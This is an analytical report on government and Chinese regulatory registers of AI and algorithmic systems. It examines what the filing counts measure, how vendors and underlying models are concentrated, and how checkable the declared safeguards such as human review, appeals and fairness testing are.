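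The list of generative AI services makes a better time series, because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) now announces additions and running totals every two months. The table below combines figures from MLex for 2025, Digital Policy Alert for spring 2026, two news items from the financial outlet Yicai (*国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026)), and the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

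| Period | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The additions sum exactly to the running totals, so either no filed service has ever closed or the CAC does not subtract the ones that do. The second explanation is far more likely in such a crowded market. The totals therefore count every filing that companies have completed since the list began, including filings for products that may no longer exist.

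Filing dates also lag behind events. According to Qian, review takes two to five months for a new model and two to three months for an application built on an existing one. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, application filings surged about three months later and new model filings about six months later. Reading these dates as launch dates would place the industry's response to DeepSeek months too late.

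On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single filing system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, and closed the old algorithm portal, according to its notice of that day. The CAC also promises in the notice that the public will be able to look up filings online, so researchers would no longer need the Word files. If the CAC merges the lists or removes duplicates as part of the change, totals from before and after it will not be comparable.

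### What the Chinese records cover

The algorithm list began with recommendation feeds and now consists mostly of generative AI. Pi and colleagues found few entries in 2022 and a surge from mid-2023, nearly all of it generative AI. By November 2025, companies that offer generative AI directly to users accounted for 67.3% of entries, and companies that supply it to business clients accounted for another 20%. The remaining entries, about 740, cover recommendation, search, filtering, ranking and scheduling.

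A language model produced Trivium's breakdown by sector, which stops at April 2025. The largest groups were multimedia tools, with 1,114 records, and general-purpose AI, with 939. Education (222), health (203) and e-commerce (151) came next, and agriculture had 11. Trivium calls the two largest groups "foundational", and together they make up 55% of the list. Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*, a newsletter article based on the same spreadsheet, claims that over half of the registered tools are foundation models, meaning large models on which others build. The data do not support this, because Trivium's multimedia group includes face-swapping apps, voice changers and noise reduction, and its general-purpose group includes translators.

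Names are also a poor guide. Of the 3,739 records, 971 have the Chinese term for "large model" in the name, but Trivium suspects that most of these are lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The published fields do not state what a model was built from, so they do not show how many are original.

Pi and colleagues also report that 76% of the 3,787 filers had registered only one algorithm. This shows that most filers added a single AI feature or product, and for many of them AI is probably not the main business. It doesn't show that most filers are small, as Pi and colleagues conclude, because the number of records measures how many public algorithms a filer has declared and has little to do with its size. IKEA, HP and GE Healthcare each had one record in Trivium's list.

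The lists also leave out a lot of development. Qian points out that both track families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry. A few companies filed again for updates in 2022 and 2023, but the practice died out. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, released a series of new versions in 2025, and Qian found one entry for each family. New filings from the leading developers slowed that year even though it was one of their busiest periods, so a count of records would have wrongly suggested that development was slowing.

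### Records and running systems

Outside China, many registers record the stage each system has reached, but the entries vary widely. Das and Guha sorted them into common categories for the 89% of their 8,368 records that gave a stage. Of these, 49.5% described systems in operation, 26.9% systems in development, 16.6% pilots and 6.5% retired systems. About 3,700 records, fewer than half of the total, therefore clearly describe a system in operation.

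In the Dutch register, 91% of the records with a known stage are operational. In the Canadian register, 44% are still in development, which would be about 180 of the 409 systems listed at launch. The American share in development is 44.6%. The American inventory has 2.4 times as many records as the Dutch register, but the gap is smaller when systems in development are left out. If every American record stated its stage, about 1,610 uses were in development and at most 2,000 were in pilot, in use or retired. That is less than 1.5 times the roughly 1,370 operational algorithms in the Dutch register.

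To measure how much two registers differ in this respect, Das and Guha used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of each stage in the two registers, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

The sums run over all the stages. The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no stage in common. France and the United Kingdom score 0.025, so their totals at least count similar things. The Netherlands and Colombia, where 65.5% of records are in development, score 0.698. Much of this difference probably comes from the reporting rules, since an agency that must list its plans every year will show more unfinished work than a municipality that chooses when to publish.

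Conversely, one system can have several records. A Chinese chatbot may need a record on each track. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners, call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. Every app that another business builds on the chatbot's model adds a registration. The two columns in the table of services and applications total 2,200, which is a reasonable count of approved services and apps but not of models.

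The Cyberspace Administration of China now requires every live app to display the name and number of the filed model it uses. Researchers who collected those notices may be able to work out how many apps depend on each model.

At the other extreme, a single record can cover a very large product. Xinhua's *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reprints a CAC notice about seven generative AI services that run on phones. One of them, Apple Intelligence, is the set of AI features built into Apple's devices and counts as one service out of 1,245.

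### New systems or new reporting?

The American inventory grew by 1,478 records, or 69%, in 2025. NASA accounted for 28% of that growth, going from 18 records to 425 after it began to include research uses. Its increase reflects a change in reporting and is almost no evidence of whether NASA used more AI than the year before.

The net increase also doesn't show how many records were added and how many were dropped. Das and colleagues linked 1,332 records in the 2024 file to records in the 2025 file, which left 801 older records without a successor and 2,279 newer ones without a predecessor. Nobody has established how many of the 2,279 are new systems.

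Pi and colleagues counted fewer than ten records in Britain's register in 2022, when filing was voluntary. After filing became compulsory in 2024, the number reached roughly eighty by 2025, and Das and Guha found 133 in mid-2026. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that departments may also have had fewer tools in 2022, but the growth is best read as progress in filing, because departments filing for the first time have to describe tools they already run. A compulsory register will therefore grow in its first years even if nobody deploys anything new.

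The Chinese services list has had one publisher and broadly the same rule since 2024, which makes its growth more informative. The Digital Policy Alert entry for January and February 2026 recorded 48 new services, and the figure for September and October was 133. But enforcement changed during the same period. In July the CAC reported that a campaign against abuses in AI applications had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly bulletin, *人工智能月刊* (2026). Registrations of applications then rose from 68 in May and June to 133 in the next two months and 224 in the two after that. The campaign gave developers who had not registered a reason to do so, so part of this rise probably consists of apps that were already online.

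### Do subsidies inflate the Chinese count?

Shenzhen pays a subsidy of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm, and some cities pay more. Qian found dozens of cities that pay a one-time reward of between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. That is more than the roughly $535,000 that the Chinese developer MiniMax reported spending to rent the computing power to train its M1 model. Local governments also benefit from more filings because they use the totals to advertise themselves, as the Beijing municipal government did in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

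As evidence that this matters, Qian notes that the provinces that can afford the highest rewards also have the most filings. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the same provinces have the engineers, investors and company head offices, and would lead without any subsidy. Qian therefore only warns against treating the numbers as a measure of innovation.

A company could collect several rewards by splitting one product into many algorithms, but most filers have only one record. The list has 5,822 records from 3,787 filers, so splitting under a single company name can explain at most 2,035 records, or 35%. The true figure must be much lower, since ByteDance and Tencent have many products. This limit does not cover a company that files through several subsidiaries or one that files a product it never intends to run.

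A better test would compare filings in a city before and after its subsidy began with those in a similar city that had none. Researchers could do this because the long numbers on algorithm filings appear to begin with the government's standard code for the filer's district. For example, the number of IKEA's filing in Trivium's spreadsheet begins with 310104, the code for Xuhui. Until someone runs this test, the best guess is that subsidies affect when and where companies file, and add some marginal products to the algorithm track, where the check is procedural. They are less likely to have created many entries on the generative AI list, because those companies must get through several rounds of testing, and a company with a public chatbot has to file with or without a subsidy.

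### Users, decisions and people affected

No register publishes a number of users, decisions or affected people that a researcher could add up across its records. None of the 23 fields that Das and Guha compared is for such a number, and the field for intended users covers only who they are. A filer may mention volumes in a free-text answer, as some British departments do, but most records don't show whether a tool handles ten cases a year or a million. China collects monthly user numbers in its algorithm filings but does not publish them.

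Figures on use therefore come from elsewhere, and they are hard to match with the registers. Cao (2026), a *China Daily* reporter, cites an official estimate that 602 million people in China used generative AI in December 2025. A month later, the Beijing municipal government reported that the city's leading models had a combined 1.439 billion registered users. The second number is more than twice the first, even though it covers only one city's companies, presumably because it counts people once per account and includes abandoned accounts.

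Use is also spread very unevenly across systems. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had more than 382 million monthly active users in the first half of 2026, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). In a count of filings, Doubao counts the same as each of the ten products for pets in Trivium's list. In government registers, a program that scores every benefit claim in a country and a chatbot for one office's staff likewise count as one record each.

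### What the totals do support

The counts are best read as minimums because they leave out systems that nobody recorded. By November 2025, 3,787 differently named organisations in China had completed an algorithm filing. If subsidiaries are as common among them as Trivium estimated for its own list, they represent about 3,200 separate companies. China's filings also exclude, by design, systems that companies use only internally. In the United States, agencies reported at least 1,332 of the same uses in two successive years, which is better evidence of lasting activity than the total of 3,611. Dutch public bodies describe about 1,370 algorithms as operational.

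The totals also give a rough picture of the Chinese market's structure. On 31 October 2026 the CAC's list had 1,245 services that had gone through the regulator's own tests, while the algorithm list was several times longer. In the first ten months of 2026, filed services grew by 66% and registered applications by 120%, so applications are catching up with the models they are built on. Trivium predicted this shift in 2025, when it expected competition to move from basic models to products that use them. Stricter enforcement explains some of the autumn jump, but for the first time since the lists began, companies registered more applications over a ten-month stretch (520) than they filed new services (497).

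## Who builds and supplies the registered systems

Much of the growth in China's lists now comes from apps that call another company's model, so the company named on a record often isn't the one that built the model. Governments elsewhere buy many of their systems from vendors. Records can therefore cluster around a few filers, vendors or underlying models.

Suppose ten ministries each register a chatbot bought from a different reseller, and all ten chatbots use the same language model. The register would list ten ministries and ten vendors, but a flaw in the model would affect all ten ministries. The model often matters most for safety, yet registers document it less well than they document the agency or the vendor.

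Das and Guha's concentration index covers only the organisations that file records. It ranged from 0 to 0.17 across the registers, with a median of 0.018. Singapore scored highest, because the National University of Singapore accounts for 46.7% of its records and five organisations account for 93.3%. Its register is a catalogue of technologies on offer, so the university is probably listed as a developer. The Dutch register's score of 0.008 means that many public bodies file records, but the score would be the same if they all bought from the same three software companies.

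### China's filers

China's algorithm list is spread across many filers. The single-entry filers that Pi and colleagues counted account for roughly half of its entries, while the top five filers together had 105, less than 2%. In the American inventory, the top five agencies file more than half of the records.

Grouping subsidiaries under their parents raises the leaders' share, but not by much. The 20 technology companies in Trivium China's main ranking had 341 of the 3,739 generative AI records in April 2025, or 9%. Trivium counts the state telecoms companies and the Chinese Academy of Sciences separately. Putting them into the same list changes the order near the top:

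| Group | Generative AI records, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Alibaba and Ant | 66 |
| Tencent | 52 |
| China Mobile | 41 |
| China Telecom | 38 |
| NetEase | 37 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | At least 30 |
| Inspur | 28 |
| Baidu | 24 |
| ByteDance | 20 |
| SenseTime | 19 |
| Zhipu AI | 14 |
| MiniMax | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 3 |
| Moonshot AI | 3 |

The number of records a group has mostly reflects how many consumer products it runs, so it is close to useless as a ranking of technical strength. A company gets a new record when it puts a generative feature into another public product, but not when it improves a model it has already filed. NetEase, which is best known for games, has twelve times as many records as DeepSeek because it runs many apps and files for each of them. Trivium knew of nothing especially innovative in NetEase's AI work.

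Trivium tried a better filter. The records distinguish tools offered to other businesses through a programming interface from tools for consumers, and Trivium reasoned that serious developers are more likely to have at least one of the first kind. That left 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. The filter removes face-swapping apps built on someone else's image generator, but it can still include companies that sell business clients a lightly adapted copy of an open model, and it's hard to believe that China has 650 companies doing advanced work on models. The filter also misses some real developers because, as Qian points out, a system made for a single business client never enters the lists.

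### Regions, the state and foreign companies

Beijing (1,060), Guangdong (735), Shanghai (616), Zhejiang (381) and Jiangsu (186) together had 2,978 of Trivium's 3,739 records, or just under 80%. In Qian's data, which run to November 2025, the same five have more than 80%. Zhejiang, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has little more than a third of Beijing's total, so regional counts are no better than company counts as a guide to strength. A record's province also depends on which subsidiary files. The record number for Ele.me, Alibaba's food-delivery service, begins with a Shanghai district code, while the other numeric codes among Trivium's Alibaba examples begin with the code for Hangzhou.

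Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) gives the city 30% of the country's filed models and 35% of models and registered apps combined. A notice reprinted by 智通財經 (2025), a Chinese-language financial news service, lists 209 filed services in Beijing at the end of 2025, which is 28% of the 748 that MLex reported nationwide. The city's 147 registered apps were 34% of the national 435. Together, these figures give Beijing a combined share of 30%, lower than the 35% the city reports. Shanghai had 211 filed services by 3 August 2026, about a fifth of the national total, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

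Trivium linked 834 records, or 22%, to the state. It counted companies that a state body controls, public research institutes, university companies, state media and any company in which a state fund holds even a few shares. It classed Huawei and ByteDance as private. Because the definition is so broad, the 22% is weak evidence of state control. It is also a rough measure of state connection, because Trivium ran the names through state databases in bulk and expects some errors.

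State-owned companies file many products but few models of their own. Trivium found 41 records for China Mobile and 38 for China Telecom across both lists. The data Qian used to track models included three from China Mobile and five from China Telecom. The dates differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Qian also found five medical assistants from public hospitals and seven customer-service assistants from state-controlled banks, and concluded that private companies had led both development and deployment since 2023.

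Government-backed organisations play a larger role in poorer regions. They filed three of Inner Mongolia's five records and four of Jilin's seven. Even in these regions, the filer's ownership does not always show the state's role. In Ningxia, a private company filed the Xiyan model, but the product is a government chatbot that answers questions about social security and housing funds.

Trivium identified only 19 foreign records (0.5%), from 13 multinationals. Canva, the Australian design company, had five and was the only multinational with a tool for business clients. The others added AI to products or services they already sold in China, such as IKEA's shopping assistant or GE Healthcare's tool for answering questions about equipment manuals. Trivium did not look closely at ownership and may have missed joint ventures, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

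### Whose model runs underneath

All 19 of those foreign records carry the numeric codes of the algorithm track. A foreign company's "large model" reached the other list only later. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reports that the Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant had passed the national review, the first such product from a foreign company in Beijing. The filer is Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company, but the text generation comes from Skylark, a model from Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video business. Counting by filer would therefore link the large model to Mercedes-Benz and leave out ByteDance.

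Chinese state companies provide similar cases. PetroChina filed the Kunlun model for oil and gas work, and state media reported that China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek helped develop it. The dairy company Mengniu built its nutrition model with unnamed technology partners. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, the electricity company State Grid announced that it would improve its Guangming model by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's outputs. Trivium examined these industry models and concluded that only China Mobile's were truly in-house.

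Some AI developers now also depend on other developers' models. Qian reports that 01.AI, a start-up with four records in Trivium's list, has mainly used DeepSeek since early 2025 to build workflows for business clients. DeepSeek's three records are therefore a poor measure of how much of the market uses its models.

A local list pairing every registered app with the filed model it calls would largely show how much runs on these models, but no city seems to publish one. Shanghai's August announcement, as TechNode described it, included neither the names nor the functions of the 11 new services. The information is scattered across the apps, because each live app has to display the name and number of the filed model it uses.

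A researcher could collect those notices from a random sample of 200 apps on the national list and estimate the share that call any one model to within about seven percentage points. The sample would miss apps whose operators ignore the rule, and the notices would not show whether another company supplied the filed "model". For example, the researcher would need a further step to trace an app that displays the Mercedes-Benz filing number to ByteDance.

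### What governments buy and what they build

Canada's register has a field for the developer, and most institutions filled it in. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems and found that institutions built 43.3% in-house, vendors built 38.1%, and 6.1% were open source. About one system in eight fell outside these groups.

Microsoft is the vendor for 46 systems, or 11% of the register. If all 46 belong to the vendor-built group, Microsoft supplies about 30% of that group. Das, Tessono and colleagues contrast this reliance on a few foreign companies with the government's talk of "sovereign AI". Reliance on vendors varies a lot between institutions. National Defence reported only in-house development, some bodies rely on a single vendor, and the Canada School of Public Service, which trains civil servants, listed 33 suppliers.

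The American share of in-house work looks similar, though the figure is older. *AI in Action*, a summary of the 2024 inventory on the website of the federal Chief Information Officers Council, puts it at about half of all reported uses. But "in-house" can mean several things. The Drug Enforcement Administration listed its chatbot for employees' policy questions as a mixture of contracted and in-house work, with OpenAI as the vendor. An agency that wrote a similar chatbot itself might reasonably call it in-house, even if a commercial model produced every answer.

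Nobody seems to have published a ranking of suppliers for Britain or the Netherlands. Pi and colleagues name the British departments with the most records, led by education, science and health, but that shows who filed the records, not who supplied the systems. The British register has a supplier field and only 133 records, so one person could count the suppliers in a few days.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report off-the-shelf commercial AI on a consolidated form instead of writing a record for each use. The rule sensibly avoids separate records for every routine use, such as transcribing meetings, but it moves the most widely used products out of the main file.

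*Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), shows what such a form contains. OSHRC is a small body that decides disputes over workplace-safety penalties. The form lists common tasks, and for each one the agency answers yes or no, names the product and gives a range for the number of licences. For editing images, OSHRC entered Microsoft 365 apps and 1 to 100 licences. A count of Microsoft's products in the main inventory would miss entries like this one, so researchers measuring the reach of tools such as Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, need both sets of files.

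### The American vendor field

The 2025 inventory has a column for the vendor's name. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* extracted from OMB's official file every high-impact use with an entry in that column. There were 115 out of 445 (26%). The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security reported 91 of the 115, and the Departments of Health and Human Services and Veterans Affairs reported none of them.

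Of the 115 entries, 98 name an outside supplier that a reader can identify. These make up 22% of the 445 uses. Eleven of the other entries are placeholders. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wrote "Law Enforcement Sensitive" for four face-recognition uses, the FBI wrote "AI Service Provider" for three licence-plate readers and a translation tool, and the remaining three are two entries of "Not available" and one of "Vendor proprietary". Three more entries give only open-source development, two name other parts of the government, and one gives the vendor as Python, a programming language. Secrecy varies by agency. Unlike ICE, the US Marshals Service named the supplier of its face recognition, Clearview AI.

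Agencies also report how they acquired each system. In these 115 rows, they marked 75 as bought from a vendor, 35 as a mixture of contracted and in-house work, and one as entirely in-house. These rows can't show how common contracting is across all high-impact uses, because they include only systems with a vendor listed, and an agency that built a system alone has no vendor to list.

Names in the vendor column are not standardized. NEC, the Japanese electronics company, appears in nine rows under five wordings, and a search for the exact entry "NEC" finds only five of those rows. Axon, which makes police body cameras, appears under two names. One row lists Westlaw, a legal database, as the vendor, while three others list its owner, Thomson Reuters. Matching the names to companies is manageable here because the whole list fits on a few pages.

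A harder problem is that the single vendor cell has to cover everyone from the model's maker to the agency that passes the system on. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses NEC's software to match travellers' faces. ICE uses the same capability in Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app for officers' phones, and writes in its vendor cell that it gets access through CBP and has no contract with NEC. The Transportation Security Administration's touchless identity check also runs on CBP's service and NEC's algorithm. A researcher using a database of government contracts would miss that all three agencies depend on NEC, and can see it in the register only because officials wrote more than the form required.

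Other rows list only the intermediary. The State Department lists the consulting firm Deloitte as the vendor of a system that helps review documents for declassification, but the row doesn't identify the model.

### How large could one vendor's share be?

With so many blanks, no single percentage for a vendor is defensible, but the data do set limits. Let *N* be the number of records, *k* the number that name the vendor, and *u* the number with no usable information about the vendor. Then

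lowest share = k ÷ N

highest share = (k + u) ÷ N

A vendor's lowest possible share assumes that none of the uninformative records involve it, and its highest assumes that all of them do. For high-impact uses, *N* is 445 and *u* is 341 (330 blank cells and 11 placeholders). NEC has nine rows, so its share is between 9 ÷ 445 = 2.0% and (9 + 341) ÷ 445 = 78.7%.

| Company | Rows with exactly this name | Rows after grouping | Lowest share | Highest share |
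|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 5 | 9 | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Axon | 3 | 5 | 1.1% | 77.8% |
| Microsoft | 3 | 5 | 1.1% | 77.8% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 4 | 0.9% | 77.5% |
| SAS | 4 | 4 | 0.9% | 77.5% |

For every vendor, the interval is *u* ÷ *N* wide, or about 77 percentage points. Two rows name Microsoft and OpenAI and count toward both.

NEC accounts for nine of the 98 rows with a usable name, or about 9%, but that figure is probably too high for the government as a whole. The blank records almost certainly differ from the completed ones, and all nine NEC rows come from Homeland Security, which fills in the field unusually often.

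If half of the 330 blank records describe systems that agencies built themselves, in line with the 2024 figure for all uses, NEC's highest possible share falls to 42%. Reading the descriptions would lower it much further, because NEC's rows all concern identity checks, and a company that supplies face matching is unlikely to have supplied a tool that predicts medical risk. If only 40 of the blank records involved matching faces or fingerprints, NEC's highest possible share would be 60 ÷ 445, or about 13%, even with all 11 placeholders counted as NEC's. The 40 is invented, but finding the real number would take a few hours with the official file.

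These limits apply to vendors. The upper limit for underlying models is higher, because a system listed under Deloitte or another integrator may also run on a model from OpenAI or Google. Agencies could fix much of this without a new form by naming both companies in the vendor cell, as the Social Security Administration did when it wrote "Microsoft / OpenAI" for two of its tools.

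## What safeguards the filings declare

If an agency has made public how it protects the people a system affects, that information is in the register's fields on testing, human review, appeals and monitoring. The name of the supplier, such as NEC or Microsoft, does not show it. Some registers have no fields for safeguards, and in others the answers range from an empty cell to a link to a full assessment.

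### A five-step scale

| Step | What the reader finds | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No field | The form has no place for the safeguard | Nothing about the filer |
| 2. Blank field | The form has a place for it, and the filer left it empty | The filer did not report; the safeguard may still exist |
| 3. Named | "Staff review the output" | The filer claims the safeguard exists |
| 4. Described | Who reviews, at what point, and what they can change | A claim specific enough for an inspector or a claimant to test |
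| 5. Supported | A linked assessment, a test result or a figure | An outsider can examine some of the evidence |

The scale grades how much an outsider could check, not how good the protection is, since a careless office may write more than a careful one. Most of the practical value comes from moving from step 3 to step 4, because a claimant who knows that a named team must look at each case before a refusal can ask whether the team did so.

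An explicit "no" does not fit the scale and should not count as a low score. Readers learn about as much from a withheld answer as from a blank one, unless the filer gives a reason.

### The scale applied to British records

British records allow the most detail. The government's guidance for filers, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), includes model answers for a fictional council that uses software to allocate secondary school places. These answers show departments how to fill in the form, so they are a fair guide to what officials consider a good record.

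| Field | Model answer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Admissions staff check the allocations, schools review their own, a director approves, and officers can override | Described |
| Training | Officers learn to use the tool and to troubleshoot | Named, with little detail |
| Appeals | Parents have two weeks, and human officers decide | Described |
| Performance: errors | The supplier runs regular verification tests | Named |
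| Performance: bias | A minimum score for sex and religion, with a link to graphs | Supported |
| Performance: overrides and successful appeals | The council collects both numbers | Named |
| Impact assessments | A summary, or a link to the full document | Described or supported |

The bias test is the only performance answer that reaches the top step. The council requires a "demographic parity" above 0.85, which measures whether children get their preferred school at similar rates across groups. If the score is the usual ratio of the lower rate to the higher one, and 80% of girls and 70% of boys get their first choice, then

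0.70 ÷ 0.80 = 0.875

and the tool passes. At 68% for boys the score would be exactly 0.85 and the council would have to reconfigure the model.

Even this answer is narrow. The council lists disability among the sensitive data it holds but sets no threshold for it. The tool also contains a neural network that estimates travel times. The example gives no performance figures for that network, although the guidance requires a separate section for each model.

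The guidance does not require a department to summarise an impact assessment if it links to an openly accessible copy, so a short answer with a working link can be better evidence than a long answer without one. A department that considers an appeals process unnecessary should explain why in a sentence, so an empty appeals field departs from the guidance.

Documents related to a tool's register record can matter as much as the record itself. *Universal Credit Advances Model* is the British register's record of a fraud-prevention model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who cannot wait for their first payment of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. The model, a classifier trained on labelled examples, rates the risk of each request before DWP pays.

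The public evidence about this model's safeguards sits at several different steps:

- **Fairness testing is supported.** In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It found "minimal concerns" of discrimination or of harm to legitimate claimants, but also announced that it would retrain the model, partly to reduce inconsistencies in the disparities it had measured.
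- **Human decision-making is only named in the department's public statement.** A spokesperson quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* said that "real people always make the final call". That leaves open what those people see, how long they have and how often they disagree with the model.
- **The exclusion of nationality rests on an outside body's word.** IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that data DWP shared with it, including on a site visit, had assured it that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. Outsiders have the watchdog's conclusion without the data behind it.

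The fairness assessment is rated "supported", the top step, because a reader can examine it, but the rating does not mean the assessment was independent, since DWP assessed its own model. DWP has also reported to Parliament on an assessment of the model's effectiveness, in the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which is dated 10 July and was published by the Public Accounts Committee in September.

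In the 2022 record of their domestic-abuse tool, by contrast, the two police forces only promise an impact assessment, so it belongs at step 3 at most, however much detail surrounds it.

### Which registers have the fields

Das and Guha found that registers agree on basic description and part ways on safeguards:

| Field | Registers with it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| System name and responsible organisation | 16 |
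| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, and stage of development | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Outside evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| Appeals | 1 (United States) |

The British entry in this comparison is wrong. Pi and colleagues' breakdown of the British template lists fields for appeals and for risks and mitigations. Das and Guha probably missed these fields because they worked from the register's searchable index, which labels each record by organisation, function, phase and region, and did not code the long text underneath. They report that British records are 99.6% to 100% complete, which is much more plausible for a handful of short labels than for dozens of free-text answers. With Britain corrected, two registers have a field for appeals and three have one for risks, so both fields are still rare.

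The comparison also leaves out cities. The Eurocities Algorithmic Transparency Standard, which nine European cities developed together, requires cities to describe performance monitoring, human intervention and ways to object, according to Peljto and colleagues. It also has an optional field on whether the data are biased and how the city compensates. Participation is voluntary, so the requirements aren't binding.

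Peljto and colleagues point to another gap, which limits how often a record can reach step 5. Neither the Eurocities standard nor the Dutch one has a field for attaching a model card or a datasheet, the documents in which developers usually report a model's test results and the origin of its training data. A filer could paste a link into a free-text answer, but nothing on the form prompts them to.

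Das and Guha looked for 23 fields in each of the 16 registers and found 187 of a possible 368. About half of the possible fields are therefore missing from the registers themselves, regardless of what filers enter. Filers completed 115 of the 187 fields (61.5%) in every eligible record and 24 (12.8%) in fewer than half of eligible records.

Safeguard fields seem to be completed less often than the average field. Das and Guha describe completion of the American appeals field as low, without giving a figure, and the American inventory already has the lowest overall average of the 16. Dutch records are about 84% complete on average across all fields, but a study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024), cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that only 5% of Dutch entries included a fundamental-rights assessment.

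Completion rates count a cell that says "yes" and a cell that links to a forty-page assessment as equally complete, so they separate step 2 from the steps above it but don't distinguish among those higher steps. Nobody appears to have graded a whole register on whether its safeguards are supported or only named. Britain's 133 records would be a manageable place to start.

### Two German platforms against a checklist

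Peljto and colleagues came closest to such a grading, for Germany, which has no national register. They made checklists from the requirements in Lorenz's 2025 proposal for a national register, published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, and applied the checklists to two existing platforms using only publicly visible information. *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (MaKI) lists AI in public administration and had 115 active systems in May 2026. *Plattform Lernende Systeme* promotes German AI research and industry and had 1,305 projects.

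Each item got one of four ratings. "Yes" means the information is visible and complete, and "no" means it is missing where a visitor could expect to find it. "Partially" means a feature exists but falls short, and "no access" means an outsider cannot judge the item, as with encryption or internal quality checks. The "no access" rating keeps a lack of evidence from counting as a failure.

Both platforms did reasonably well on basic information and poorly on risk. MaKI has fields for data-protection impact assessments, which EU law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, but these were empty, without public explanation, for every system the team analysed. MaKI publishes a risk classification but not the reasoning or method behind it. *Plattform Lernende Systeme* has no risk information. On the five-step scale, MaKI's data-protection assessments are at step 2 and its risk classification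 at step 3, while the other platform is at step 1 throughout.

Peljto and colleagues rated MaKI's empty fields "partially" because the infrastructure exists. This is generous, since an empty field is no more useful than a missing one to someone whose data a listed system processes, although it is easier to fix and shows who should fix it. The summary charts also need caution because they weight every item equally. Failing to display an agency's logo counts against MaKI as much as failing to discuss the results of a fundamental-rights assessment. Peljto and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers not to treat the charts as an overall score.

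Lorenz proposes a simple remedy. Nine of the proposal's 30 fields cover risk and impact, and they come in pairs. One field in each pair records whether and how the agency did an assessment, and the other records what the assessment found. If a filer fills in only the first, readers can see that the filing stops at "named" or "described". The register's operator would still not check the assessments, so the proposal would improve the declarations without verifying them.

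### The American high-impact label

In the United States, each agency decides which of its AI uses to label high-impact. If a use loses the label, the agency no longer has to answer the questions about safeguards for it.

The test for the label narrowed in 2025. Under the Biden administration's rules, agencies flagged uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. The Trump administration's version covers uses whose output is "the principal basis" for a decision or action. The change matters a great deal for the many government systems that inform a person who then decides.

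*Urgent Journal Messages*, a British record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a model that reads messages from Universal Credit claimants and predicts which ones may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer them sooner. No one at DWP refuses a benefit because of the model's score, so an American agency with the same tool could argue that the model is not the principal basis for any decision. But a claimant in danger may wait longer for a reply if the model misses their message. The agency would find it much harder to leave the tool out under the wording "significantly influence".

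Two researchers criticised the new wording in interviews with FedScoop. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist defending the Biden administration policy she worked on, argued that it is often hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to tell whether the system is part of the decision-making process.

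A label covering every system that is part of a decision would be clearer, but it would include nearly every search tool and summary, so agencies would have to spread their assessments thinly over systems that can do little harm. The narrow test concentrates effort on fewer systems. Its weakness is that the agency that would have to do the extra work also decides whether the work is necessary.

The numbers are consistent with some narrowing:

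| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Rights- or safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Labelled uses | 351 | 445 |
| Share of inventory | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Part of the drop in share comes from NASA's newly reported research uses, since only one of the agency's uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is 13.9%, so its new records account for a little over a third of the drop.

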